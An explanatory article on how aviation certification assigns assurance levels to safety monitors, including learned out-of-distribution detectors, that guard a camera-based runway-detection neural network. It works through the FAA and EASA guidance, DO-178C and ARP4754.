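# Assuring a safety monitor that is itself a learned model in aircraft systems

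## Monitors, assurance levels and out-of-distribution detectors

A safety monitor is part of an aircraft system that checks another function, called the guarded function, and triggers a safe response when that function goes wrong. It may warn the crew, cut the function off or hand over to a backup. Avionics (the electronic systems of an aircraft) have contained monitors for decades, and many do little more than compare a few numbers.

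Manufacturers and researchers now want neural networks to do jobs such as finding the runway in a camera image during landing. A neural network computes its output from a very large number of numerical weights fitted to example data, so an engineer has no written rule to check. A common proposal is to add a monitor to the network. The monitor is often a second learned model, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags inputs unlike those in the network's training data.

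Someone then has to persuade a certification authority that the detector is good enough. How good it must be depends on how severely a failure would affect the aircraft, which civil aviation rates on an established scale.

### Failure conditions

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard that one or more failures or errors contribute to. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to meet the agency's safety rule for the systems of large airplanes. It sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives a maximum frequency for each. The last column below adds the assurance level that normally goes with each class.

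| Failure condition | Effect | Average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
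| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the hours the fleet will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million hours. A hazardous condition at its ceiling of 10⁻⁷ would occur about five times over the fleet's life. A catastrophic one at 10⁻⁹ would have an expected count of 0.05, so it would probably never occur.

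The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divides the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however low its calculated probability. It counts a set of failures as single if the applicant cannot show that they are independent, so a network and a monitor that fail for the same reason could count as one failure.

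### Why there are levels

Probabilities of this kind suit parts that fail at random, such as sensors and power supplies, because engineers can estimate their failure rates from bench tests and service records. If two independent sensors each fail about once in 100,000 hours, a safety analyst can calculate that the chance of both failing in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

The FAA distinguishes a failure, after which a component no longer works as intended, from an error, which includes a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. If a programmer puts the wrong sign in a formula, every copy of the software has that error from its first flight. Two channels that run the same program on the same inputs will go wrong at the same time, so the probability that both go wrong is not the product of their separate probabilities.

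A simple device can be assured by testing everything. The FAA observes that this may be impossible for an integrated or complex system, either because nobody can determine all the states of the system and its neighbouring systems or because too many tests would be needed. The alternative is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. This work has to be more rigorous when the possible effect on the aircraft is worse, and assurance levels A to E grade that rigour. The levels do not specify failure rates, so level A means that software has been through the strictest process, not that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

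The extra rigour is easiest to see in software. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out, level by level, the argument that the software standard DO-178C leaves implicit. Level E has no objectives. At level D, the argument runs from the system requirements to the software's high-level requirements, and from there to the executable code. Level C adds low-level requirements and the software architecture. Level B adds independence, meaning that someone other than the author carries out certain checks, and level A requires more independence.

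DO-178C is one of three documents that an engineer meets at once:

- **ARP4754**, from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. It includes validation (are the requirements right?) and verification (does the design meet them?).
- **DO-178C**, from the US body RTCA, covers software. The series began in 1982, and the current edition dates from 2011.
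- **DO-254**, also from RTCA, covers electronic hardware.

The edition of ARP4754 matters a little. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) replaced revision A of 2010, but the FAA circular that recognizes the standard in the United States, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still names revision A. The FAA has dealt with this informally in its *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), which says that the old circular addresses the required aspects of revision B. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) non-binding memorandum, *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), works from ED-79B, the European equivalent of ARP4754B, and lets applicants use either text.

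Assurance levels apply both to functions and to the items that implement them, which are bounded pieces of software or hardware. For example, locating the runway would be a function, and the program that does it would be an item. Under its 2011 circular, the FAA expects the applicant to propose and justify both levels in the certification plan, and the agency must agree to them. The two levels need not match, and a monitor's level depends on the allocation rules.

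### What a monitor does

Large aircraft take the airspeed on the pilots' displays from more than one source. A comparator is an ordinary monitor that subtracts one airspeed from the other many times a second. If the difference stays above a fixed limit for a fixed time (for example, 10 knots for two seconds), it raises an alert. The FAA lists these alerts among its certification issues and says that a display that removes clutter when its two sources diverge must still show what the crew needs to recognise misleading data.

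The comparator is a simple monitor, meaning one built from explicit written rules. A reviewer can read the whole rule in one line, and a tester can try values on either side of each limit. In a learned monitor, a fitting procedure has set some or all of the decision rule from data.

Even a simple monitor can stop working without affecting normal flight, because the function it guards carries on as before. The FAA calls a failure latent when nothing detects or announces it as it occurs. If a latent failure could combine with another failure to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the applicant must eliminate it if practical and otherwise ensure that it can persist only for a short time.

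The comparator also needs a second airspeed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to a deep neural network, so it is hard to find an independent answer to compare with. Researchers have therefore turned to monitors that learn what is normal from the training data.

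### How an out-of-distribution detector works

One well-known design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. It has room to keep only what is typical of the images it has practised on, so it should rebuild familiar images well and strange ones badly. A detector for the runway network would work like this:

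1. Engineers train the autoencoder on the images that they used to train the runway network.
2. For any image x, the detector computes a score, the reconstruction error. With n pixels, where xᵢ is the value of a pixel and x̂ᵢ its rebuilt value, the score is s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².
3. Engineers compute the score for many training images and choose a threshold τ, for instance the value that 99% of those scores stay below. (A careful team holds some of the images back from step 1 for this purpose, since an autoencoder tends to rebuild the very images it has practised on better than new ones of the same kind.)
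4. In flight, the detector accepts an image if s(x) ≤ τ and rejects it otherwise. On a rejection, the system discards the runway position and falls back on something else.

Dario and colleagues built a simpler detector, without a neural network, for their runway experiment. They measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each training image, fitted a curve to each of the four properties, and marked off the extremes, giving 1% as an example cut-off. The detector rejects a new image if any of its four values falls in an extreme region. With either kind of detector, the choice of threshold means that some ordinary images will be rejected. If each of four independent checks rejected 1% of them, together they would reject nearly 4%.

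A detector can err by accepting a dangerously wrong output (a missed detection) or by rejecting a correct one (a false alarm). Here are four images with invented scores and the detector's decision on each at three thresholds.

| Image | Score | Runway position | τ = 0.030 | τ = 0.045 | τ = 0.060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.02 | Correct | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Thin haze | 0.04 | Wrong | Reject | **Missed detection** | **Missed detection** |
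| Low sun | 0.05 | Correct | **False alarm** | **False alarm** | Accept |
| Heavy sensor noise | 0.09 | Wrong | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The strict threshold of 0.030 rejects both wrong positions, along with a good one. Raising it to 0.060 keeps both good positions but lets a wrong one through, and 0.045 gives one mistake of each kind. No threshold gets all four images right, because the autoencoder scores the harmless image with the low sun as more unusual than the dangerous one with the haze. Real detectors have this problem too, and its extent has to be measured.

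The FAA defines "failure" to include both malfunction and loss of function. A missed detection lets a malfunction reach the aircraft, here a false runway position close to the ground. A false alarm removes a function that was working. This may lead only to an aborted landing if the pilots can see the runway, but the consequences may be much worse if the aircraft has no other landing guidance. The safety analysis has to classify the two errors separately.

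### What the monitor is looking for

The haze and low-sun cases show that the detector's score measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is different from the actual danger of a wrong output. The operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which a learned component should work, is a third notion that falls between these two.

In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, the ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of the centreline on either side and rolled by no more than 10 degrees, in clear daylight without fog or rain. An image from an aircraft rolled by 15 degrees is outside the ODD, regardless of the network's output. If the training images contain no snow, an image of a snow-covered airfield on a bright day, taken from a position within these limits, would be inside the ODD but out of distribution.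 The network may also draw a box around a taxiway instead of the runway in an ordinary image. This is a model error, meaning a wrong output of the guarded network, and it can happen whether or not the input is out of distribution.

These categories do not always coincide. A network sometimes handles unfamiliar images correctly and sometimes fails on familiar ones, so Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, treat OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for catching model errors. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. They checked the 12,212 training images of LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, against the position and attitude limits of their ODD. Only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside, and they removed the rest before training.

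Their fog test also shows that a stated limit offers protection only if a sensor can measure it. The ODD forbids fog, but the dataset has no weather records, so their ODD monitor could check only position and attitude. Neither changed when they added artificial fog to the test images, so the monitor could not detect it.

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) loosely enough to cause confusion. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses it for all three kinds of threat, and illustrates them with a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered. A third sign may be in the training data, but the network may have failed to learn it because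 of how its developers tuned the training. An assessor who reads that a monitor "detects OOD inputs" should ask which of these its developers tested.

The distinction also affects how thoroughly anyone can check the monitor. Most ODD monitors apply written rules to measured quantities, and Dario and colleagues consider that such monitors can be verified and certified. Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and many detectors of model errors, learn from data instead. A person can still inspect four fitted limits on brightness and texture. An autoencoder is harder to inspect, and its weights were fitted to the same images as the weights of the network it guards.

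An engineer who wants to count on the autoencoder in the safety argument, which is called taking safety credit for it, must show that it meets an assurance level. For software, that means tracing the code back to requirements that people wrote and reviewed. The engineer added a monitor because nobody knew how to do this for the runway network, but the autoencoder is also a neural network and may be unverifiable too.

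## Working out the assurance level a monitor needs

An engineer can work out a monitor's assurance level before deciding whether to write its rules by hand or fit them to data. The level depends on what happens to the aircraft if the monitor errs, and on which other parts would have to err at the same time for that to happen. As Holloway and Graydon observe, DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply the level, and for civil aircraft that process usually follows ARP4754.

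Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, explained the method at an FAA conference while revision A of ARP4754 was still a draft. In outline, the engineer:

1. names a failure condition and classifies its severity;
2. finds the combinations of errors that lead to it;
3. checks whether the members of each combination are independent;
4. allocates a level to each member.

The engineer repeats this for every failure condition, and each part takes the highest level that any of them demands.

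### The failure conditions of a landing by camera

For example, an airliner might land itself using a camera. A neural network finds the runway in each image, and the autopilot steers by the position the network reports. If a monitor checking the network rejects a position, a switch replaces the network with a backup, which flies a go-around (an automatic climb away from the runway) without the camera.

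The circular that defines the five severity classes, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has engineers look for failure conditions in the functions of the whole airplane, in the functions of each system and in individual pieces of equipment. One way to do this is a functional hazard assessment, in which the engineer takes each function in turn and works out the effect of losing it and the effect of its going wrong. For the landing function, two failure conditions matter most:

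- **Undetected misleading guidance.** The position is wrong and nothing reacts. Close to the ground, the aircraft may hit the terrain or land beside the runway, so this is catastrophic.
- **Loss of guidance.** The system stops steering by the camera and the aircraft goes around. Assume for now that this is major, because it adds work and takes away margin at a busy moment.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes a monitor as turning a potential malfunction into a loss of function. In this example, the monitor exchanges a catastrophic condition for a major one. If losing the guidance were as bad as following wrong guidance, the exchange would have no benefit.

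### Finding the combinations

Beland's slides call a combination of this kind a functional failure set. It is a group of members whose random failures or development errors together lead to the failure condition, and it may have only one member. These are the combinations that could send the landing aircraft the wrong way:

| Members | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Network and monitor | The network reports a wrong position and the monitor accepts it |
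| Network and switch | The monitor rejects a wrong position, but the switch leaves the network connected |
| Network and backup | The system rejects a wrong position and switches over, but the backup steers wrongly |
| Monitor and backup | The monitor rejects a correct position, and the backup steers wrongly |
| Switch alone | The switch corrupts a correct steering command on its way to the autopilot |

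An engineer who thinks of the monitor only as a protection can easily overlook the combined failure of monitor and backup, which starts with a false alarm while the network is working correctly. The switch can cause the catastrophe by itself because every steering command passes through it.

### Checking independence

Two members protect better than one only if a single mistake cannot make both fail. Two kinds of independence affect the assurance levels. Functional independence means the members have different functions and requirements, so a wrong or misread requirement is unlikely to affect both. Design independence means they have different designs, which guards against shared mistakes in software, hardware, programming languages and design tools. Separate wiring and teams are also useful, but according to Beland's slides, they do not affect the levels.

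Suppose the monitor compares the network's runway position with one calculated from satellite navigation and an airport chart. The two functions are quite different, but if both programs use the same mathematical library, an error in the library could corrupt both positions. The library would then need level A, the level required for the catastrophic condition.

The case for an autoencoder is weaker because it shares the network's camera images and training data, and perhaps its training software. If the engineers cannot show that the two are independent, which is a large task, they have to treat the pair as a single member. Both then need level A, so adding the monitor does not lower the assurance level the network needs.

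### Allocating the levels

Where the members are independent, the engineer may choose between two options. One is to give a single member the full level and allow the others to be lower. The other is to give two members the next level down. Beland's slides set out the options like this:

| Failure condition | One member, or members that are not independent | One member at the full level | Two members one level down |
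|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others at C or higher | Two at B, the others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others at D or higher | Two at C, the others at D or higher |
| Major | C | One at C, the others according to their own effects | Two at D, the others according to their own effects |
| Minor | D | One at D, the others according to their own effects | Each according to its own effects |

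"According to their own effects" means the engineer considers the worst effect an error in that member could have by itself. This also applies in the catastrophic and hazardous rows. For instance, an additional member that could cause a hazardous condition alone needs level B, even though level C would otherwise be enough in the catastrophic row.

The table comes from the draft of revision A. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same division between levels A and C under the version published in 2010. *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a page by AFuzion, which sells training in the standard, lists changes to level assignment among the main updates in revision B but does not explain them. An applicant who works to revision B should therefore take the options from revision B itself.

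Some of the certification authorities' software specialists, commenting on the draft, worried about the option of two members at level B. Beland replied that two level B items do not easily make a level A function. The developers still have to develop and integrate the complete function at level A. He added that the committee did not mean to endorse n-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope of making different mistakes.

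An engineer also cannot use the network's low error rate to justify a lower assurance level for the monitor. Even if tests suggest that the network goes wrong only once in 10,000 landings, that does not permit a level D monitor. Beland lists improperly linking probabilities to levels among the problems that the revision set out to fix.

### The levels for the runway example

In the runway example, every combination for the catastrophic condition must contain either one member at level A and none below level C, or two members at level B. The switch alone can cause the catastrophe, so it needs level A in every case.

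If the engineer assigns the network level C, any component that shares a combination with it must be at level A. That includes both the monitor and the backup. If the engineer assigns the network level B instead, the monitor and the backup can also be at level B.

| Choice | Network | Monitor | Switch | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independence | A | A | A | A |
| Network at C | C | A | A | A |
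| Network at B | B | B | A | B |
| Network at A | A | C | A | A |

The developers integrate the whole function at level A in every row. The last row is of little use here because nobody knows how to assure the network to level A.

The choice is awkward if both the network and the monitor are learned models. Lowering the monitor from A to B raises the network from C to B. The engineer can decide which of the two carries more of the burden, but cannot make it light for both. (Whether an authority will accept a learned item at any of these levels is a separate matter.)

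The switch may be easier to assure than its level suggests. According to Beland's slides, engineers can treat a simple part, such as a relay or an elementary logic device, as equivalent to level A if they have validated its requirements and fully tested or analysed it against the failure conditions. A switch that only selects one of two inputs might qualify, but one that blends the two commands over several seconds probably would not.

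The engineer also has to compare the levels of the functions with those of the items. Suppose the monitor's function is at level A and the network's function is at level C, but the software levels are reversed, with the monitor's program at C and the network's at A. A mistake in the network's functional requirements could then combine with a coding error in the monitor, and engineers would have done only level C work to prevent either one. Beland warns engineers to look for such reversals.

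In DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. Moving from A to C therefore removes only nine objectives, along with some of the requirements for independent checking. Moving from C to D removes another 29, but D is not an option in the catastrophic row.

### When the monitor inherits the level

Engineers have a rule of thumb that a monitor inherits the assurance level of the function it protects. DO-178C contains a version of this rule in section 2.4.3, "Safety Monitoring". The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that the section is unchanged from DO-178B (1992).

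Under this section, a monitor can allow the guarded software to drop to the level that corresponds to losing its function. The engineer must first establish three attributes of the monitor:

- **Level.** The monitor's software takes the level that corresponds to the most severe failure condition of the guarded function.
- **Fault coverage.** The monitor detects the faults it is meant to detect under all the necessary conditions.
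- **Independence.** The failure that causes the hazard does not also disable the monitor or the protective mechanism.

In the runway example, the network's worst failure condition is catastrophic, so the monitor needs level A. Losing the guidance is a major failure condition, so the network can drop to level C. This matches the second row of the table of choices above. Fenn and colleagues describe current practice for conventional software, in which the backup also inherits the level set by the worst failure condition.

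The combinations also explain why the rule works. If a network at C could cause a catastrophe together with just one other part, that part has to be at A. The rule doesn't hold if the network is at B, because the monitor can then be at B too. It also doesn't hold if another member is already at A. For example, if two independent monitors check the network, and both would have to miss an error before it could do harm, one monitor can be at C as long as the other is at A.

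This last case depends on both monitors being able to detect the same errors. A comparison with satellite navigation may reveal that the network has mistaken a distant road for the runway, but it cannot detect any errors if the satellite signal is jammed. The other monitor is then the only check on the network, and it needs level A.

### Three conditions for a neural network

Fenn and colleagues, who work in the aerospace industry and at the University of York, examined what the rule would require if the guarded function were a neural network. They considered a runtime assurance architecture, in which a trusted monitor, switch and backup surround an untrusted function. If those trusted parts have to reach level A, then current practice sets three conditions:

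- The network must itself reach at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
- No failure condition of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think developers could in principle protect the monitor from the network by partitioning or isolating the two. DO-178C has a related provision. According to the FAA, reviewers must confirm that a higher-level component can protect itself from erroneous inputs from a lower-level one. A level A monitor that reads the network's output therefore has to cope with impossible numbers, missing messages and positions that arrive too late.

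Fenn and colleagues are less sure that a network can meet the other two conditions. A level C network would need an agreed way to demonstrate its assurance, and none existed for learned components when they wrote. Detection is also difficult. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned models. A monitor of the operational design domain needs a complete description of that domain, which is hard to write for a camera. Some dangerous inputs also look ordinary, so developers don't expect the network to fail on them.

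The requirement to detect every failure condition is so strict that an autoencoder fails it by accepting a single hazy image with a dangerously wrong runway position. An engineer might try to relax the requirement by limiting what the monitor must detect. For instance, the monitor could be required to reject any runway position more than 100 metres from the charted one, which a simple comparison could do reliably.

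However, if a runway is 45 metres wide and the position is wrong by 40 metres to one side, the monitor accepts the position, as its requirement specifies, and the aircraft lands on the grass. The monitor offers no protection against errors of this size, so the network alone can cause the catastrophe and needs level A. Narrowing the requirement makes the monitor easier to verify, but the level C network is acceptable only if the requirement covers every error that could be catastrophic.

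The engineer also has to decide what counts as part of the monitor. A camera image usually goes through processing, such as cropping and brightness adjustment, before it reaches the network. Fenn and colleagues point out that if the monitor reads the processed image, the processing needs the same assurance level as the monitor.

The same applies to the knowledge behind the monitor's decisions. A team that develops the network to level C may discover where it performs badly, and use that to decide when the system should switch to the backup. Fenn and colleagues warn that this work may be less rigorous than the monitor's level requires. For example, if the whole safety argument rests on an autoencoder threshold of 0.045, choosing that value needs level A rigour, and so does selecting the images used to set it.

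### Taking the reduction only once

Beland jokingly used the term "DALgebra" for the options for combining design assurance levels (DALs). Two level B parts can replace one level A part, and under the hazardous row, two level C parts can replace each level B part. A team that repeated these substitutions could build a level A function out of four level C parts, or even out of level D parts.

Under the standard, engineers must stay in the table row for the original failure condition, however many times they divide a function. For a catastrophic condition, each combination must still include one member at level A or two at level B, and none can be below level C.

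Fenn and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. The reduction to level C is available only if nobody has already taken it at a higher level of the design. Suppose the manufacturer has divided the landing between two independent functions, satellite guidance at level A and camera guidance at level C. The camera team might see that its function is at C, use the row for major conditions, and put the network and its monitor at D. That would add a second reduction to the one the satellite guidance already justified, so the network and the monitor must both stay at C.

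Some architectures do not qualify for a reduction. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses neural networks for some inputs and a lookup table for those the networks handle poorly. Only one of the two can supply the right answer at any given moment, so neither can serve as a backup for the other. Every channel, along with the logic that chooses between them, therefore inherits the full level. Likewise, if a landing system used a network by day and a conventional method by night, the conventional method would not justify lowering the network's level.

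By Beland's reasoning, the rarity of dangerous images would not justify a lower assurance level for a monitor used in landing by camera. For systems that protect against outside threats such as fire or windshear (a sudden change in the wind), he allows the level to depend partly on how likely the threat is. He excludes operations that the crew carries out intentionally, such as automatic landing, and landing by camera would fall under the same exclusion.

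Availability can also invalidate an allocation. According to Beland's slides, if one member is available much more of the time than another, it should generally have the higher level. In the runway example, if the level A monitor were out of service on one landing in ten, the aircraft would depend on a level C network alone for that landing. The operator would therefore have to prohibit landings by camera whenever the monitor was not working.

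### When a false alarm sets the level

The example has assumed so far that losing the guidance is a major condition. This may be reasonable at 500 feet, where the aircraft has plenty of room to climb away. It is harder to defend at 30 feet in fog, because the engines take time to reach full thrust and the aircraft may touch the ground before it climbs. The safety analysis might classify the loss at that height as hazardous. After touchdown, the aircraft may be too slow to take off again but still fast enough to run off the runway in fog, so the analysis might classify a loss of steering guidance there as catastrophic.

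Either a false alarm or a network that stops producing positions can cause the loss without any other error. Each is therefore a combination with one member, so the severity of the loss sets a minimum assurance level for both.

| Loss of guidance | Minimum for the network | Minimum for the monitor | Options that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | C | Network at C with monitor at A, or both at B |
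| Hazardous | B | B | Both at B, or network at B with monitor at A |
| Catastrophic | A | A | Both at A |

In the hazardous case, assigning the monitor level A no longer lowers the network's required level to C. In the catastrophic case, the monitor does not reduce the network's level, and the designers need a second source of guidance that can take over without a dangerous gap.

If the monitor were switched off below 30 feet to avoid a false alarm at the worst moment, it would miss every wrong position there, and the network could cause a catastrophe on its own. The network would then need level A for the last few seconds of the flight, and so in practice for the whole flight.

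The engineer needs a separate requirement for how often the monitor may interrupt a landing, because a high assurance level does not make false alarms rare. If the camera supplies ten images a second, a detector whose threshold rejects 1% of ordinary images will reject one about every ten seconds. Developing the detector to level B would only ensure that it does so as specified. Rushby, who argues for monitors, similarly says that the analysis must also consider unnecessary alarms.

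### A detector without safety credit

A detector needs a high assurance level only if the safety argument depends on it or if its own errors could cause serious harm. To find out whether the argument depends on it, the engineer can remove the detector from every combination and check the levels again. If they are all still sufficient, the detector has no safety credit.

Suppose a simple monitor at level A already catches every dangerous error the network makes, and the manufacturer wants to add an autoencoder. The level the autoencoder needs depends on what it can do. The assumption about the simple monitor does not apply to the last row below.

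| Use of the autoencoder | Safety credit | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It records unfamiliar images for engineers to study after the flight | None | E |
| It turns on a caution light, and an unnecessary caution is a minor condition | None | D |
| It can trigger a go-around, and an unnecessary go-around is a major condition | None | C |
| It is the only protection against some dangerous errors of a level C network | Yes | A |

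Even at level E, the recording detector could help the developers improve the next version of the network by showing which airports and weather conditions are missing from the training data. They would still have to show that the detector cannot disturb the parts at higher levels, for example by using so much computer time that the simple monitor responds late.

It is difficult to keep such a detector out of the safety argument, because a team that has measured how many wrong positions its autoencoder catches will want to mention the result. If the team uses that figure in the safety analysis to justify a level C network, it is taking safety credit for the autoencoder, even if the certification plan describes the autoencoder as advisory. In the runway example, the autoencoder would then need level A.

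## What aviation authorities accept for a learned monitor

As of late 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a general rule on how to certify a learned monitor. The ordinary safety rules apply in full, and the applicant and the authority must agree for each project on how a trained model can meet them. EASA's published guidance would allow learned items up to level C. The FAA has agreed on a method for one neural network, at level D.

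In the runway example, every allocation that relied on the monitor assigned it level A or B, so a learned monitor cannot fill that role under either authority's current practice. It may still be able to perform less critical functions.

### What binds an applicant

When a design has a novel feature that the ordinary specifications do not cover, EASA can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that product. It also uses certification review items, which record how an applicant will deal with an issue. The FAA's counterpart to these items is the issue paper.

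EASA's special condition for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the agency's concept paper on machine learning, from December 2021. Those objectives are therefore mandatory for any project to which the special condition applies, although the concept paper is not binding by itself.

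The condition would not fit the airliner that lands by camera, because EASA wrote it for use with the specifications for small aeroplanes, and Issue 01 of the concept paper deals only with AI that assists a human decision-maker. EASA would have to write a new condition or review item for it, presumably based on a later issue. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reported that EASA was already handling applications from several manufacturers this way and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of that year.

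### How EASA classifies a learned monitor

Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, is the most detailed statement of what EASA expects. In it, EASA defines an AI/ML constituent as a bounded group of hardware or software items that supports one function and has at least one item containing a machine learning model. The group also includes the ordinary programs that prepare the model's input and process its output.

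This definition classifies an item by what it contains, not by its role. An autoencoder contains a trained model, so it belongs to an AI/ML constituent even if it only checks another network. A check against satellite navigation uses no trained model, and existing guidance for ordinary software covers it.

The constituent needs learning assurance. EASA describes this as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with data it has not seen and withstand disturbances. For a detector, the work would go roughly like this:

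1. The engineers define what the detector must do and the conditions in which it must do it.
2. They collect separate sets of images for training, validation and testing, and check them for gaps, bias and wrong labels.
3. They train the detector, keep a record of every step from the raw images to the final weights, and estimate how well it will handle new images.
4. They test the trained detector against its requirements on independent images.
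5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, show that the conversion has not made it worse, and test it again.

The last step matters for a detector with a threshold because the developers' computer and the aircraft's may round numbers differently. If the threshold is 0.045 and an image scores 0.0449 on the developers' computer but 0.0451 on the aircraft's, the detector will reject an image in flight that it accepted in development.

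EASA also wants the applicant to choose performance measures that can be used to estimate the probability of each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. For a detector, these failure modes would include missed detections and false alarms. The estimates, which nobody calculates for ordinary software, supplement the assurance level.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. An applicant therefore has to propose methods and persuade the agency to accept them.

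### Level C for some detectors, level D for others

For supervised learning, which trains on data labeled with the right answers, EASA will at first accept a constituent only if none of its items is at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, EASA will accept only level D.

EASA has little experience of machine learning in service and no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. One requires a generalisation bound, a limit on how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the data its developers used. EASA considers the methods for establishing such bounds even less mature for unsupervised learning.

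Under these limits, the runway network could reach level C because it learns from images on which somebody has marked the runway. Its autoencoder trains on unlabelled images, so it counts as unsupervised under EASA's definitions and can go no higher than level D. A developer could argue that each image is its own label, since the autoencoder is trained to reproduce it. EASA acknowledges that the boundaries between kinds of learning are not sharp, but a project that relies on this argument is taking a large risk.

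At level D, the autoencoder could still record unfamiliar images or turn on a caution light, but it could not trigger a go-around, which needs level C in the runway example.

EASA's limits are looser for a supervised detector, which could reach level C and trigger a go-around. To build one, the engineers could run the runway network on thousands of images, label each position as right or wrong, and train a second network to predict the label. The limits thus favour supervised detectors because of how developers train them, regardless of which kind of detector catches more errors.

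The following combines the limits with the allocation options from the draft of ARP4754A, assuming that the network and the monitor are independent and belong to separate constituents.

| Misleading guidance is | What the options require | What a learned monitor can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One member at A, or two at B | Nothing that the levels can depend on; ordinary parts must supply them |
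| Hazardous | One member at B, or two at C | Level C, with the network also at C, if the monitor is supervised |
| Major | One member at C, or two at D | Level D, with the network also at D; an autoencoder qualifies if its false alarms are no worse than minor |

Under Issue 02, a learned monitor can receive safety credit only up to the "hazardous" severity level. That level might apply if the pilots can see the runway and would probably, but not certainly, take over in time from a system that was steering wrongly.

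### Where the constituent ends

EASA does not allow engineers to reduce the assurance level for items within a constituent, but it does let them assign different levels to different constituents in the safety analysis. Whether a design is acceptable can therefore depend on where they draw the boundary between constituents.

If misleading guidance is hazardous and the engineer puts the network and a supervised detector in the same constituent, the constituent needs level B and neither item may have a lower level. EASA will not accept such a constituent. If the two are in separate constituents, each could be at level C. The engineer can argue for separating them because a constituent supports one function, and finding the runway is a different function from checking the answer. This argument is harder to make if both networks read the same cropped and brightened image.

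EASA does not allow a constituent to include level A or B items. On a strict reading, this limit covers ordinary items as well as learned ones, so a level A monitor with nothing learned in it, such as a satellite comparison, would break the limit if the engineer packaged it with the network as output processing. The monitor has to stay outside the constituent, and so does any processing it relies on, because that processing needs the same level.

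People in the industry may interpret the ban on reductions differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, write that an ML component gets no reduction merely because it is part of a larger system. If that meant the network had to take the level of the whole landing function, even a perfect simple monitor at level A could not lower the network's level to C. EASA's wording seems narrower, because it bans reductions only inside a constituent and lets applicants allocate levels down to the constituent with ARP4754B, suitably adapted. I think applicants should confirm this reading with EASA before basing a design on it.

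### What EASA has proposed since

In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) lists two newer documents, both proposals. They are a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, from 10 November 2025, and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from 3 June 2026.

In NPA 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. This is the first stage of the rulemaking. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the initial airworthiness regulation, under which EASA certifies new aircraft types, among the regulations to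 amend.

The terms of reference set no assurance levels, but they base the work on Issue 02. An applicant should therefore plan for level C at most, and check the final specifications before relying on a higher level.

Proposed Issue 03 adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, another addition. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026.

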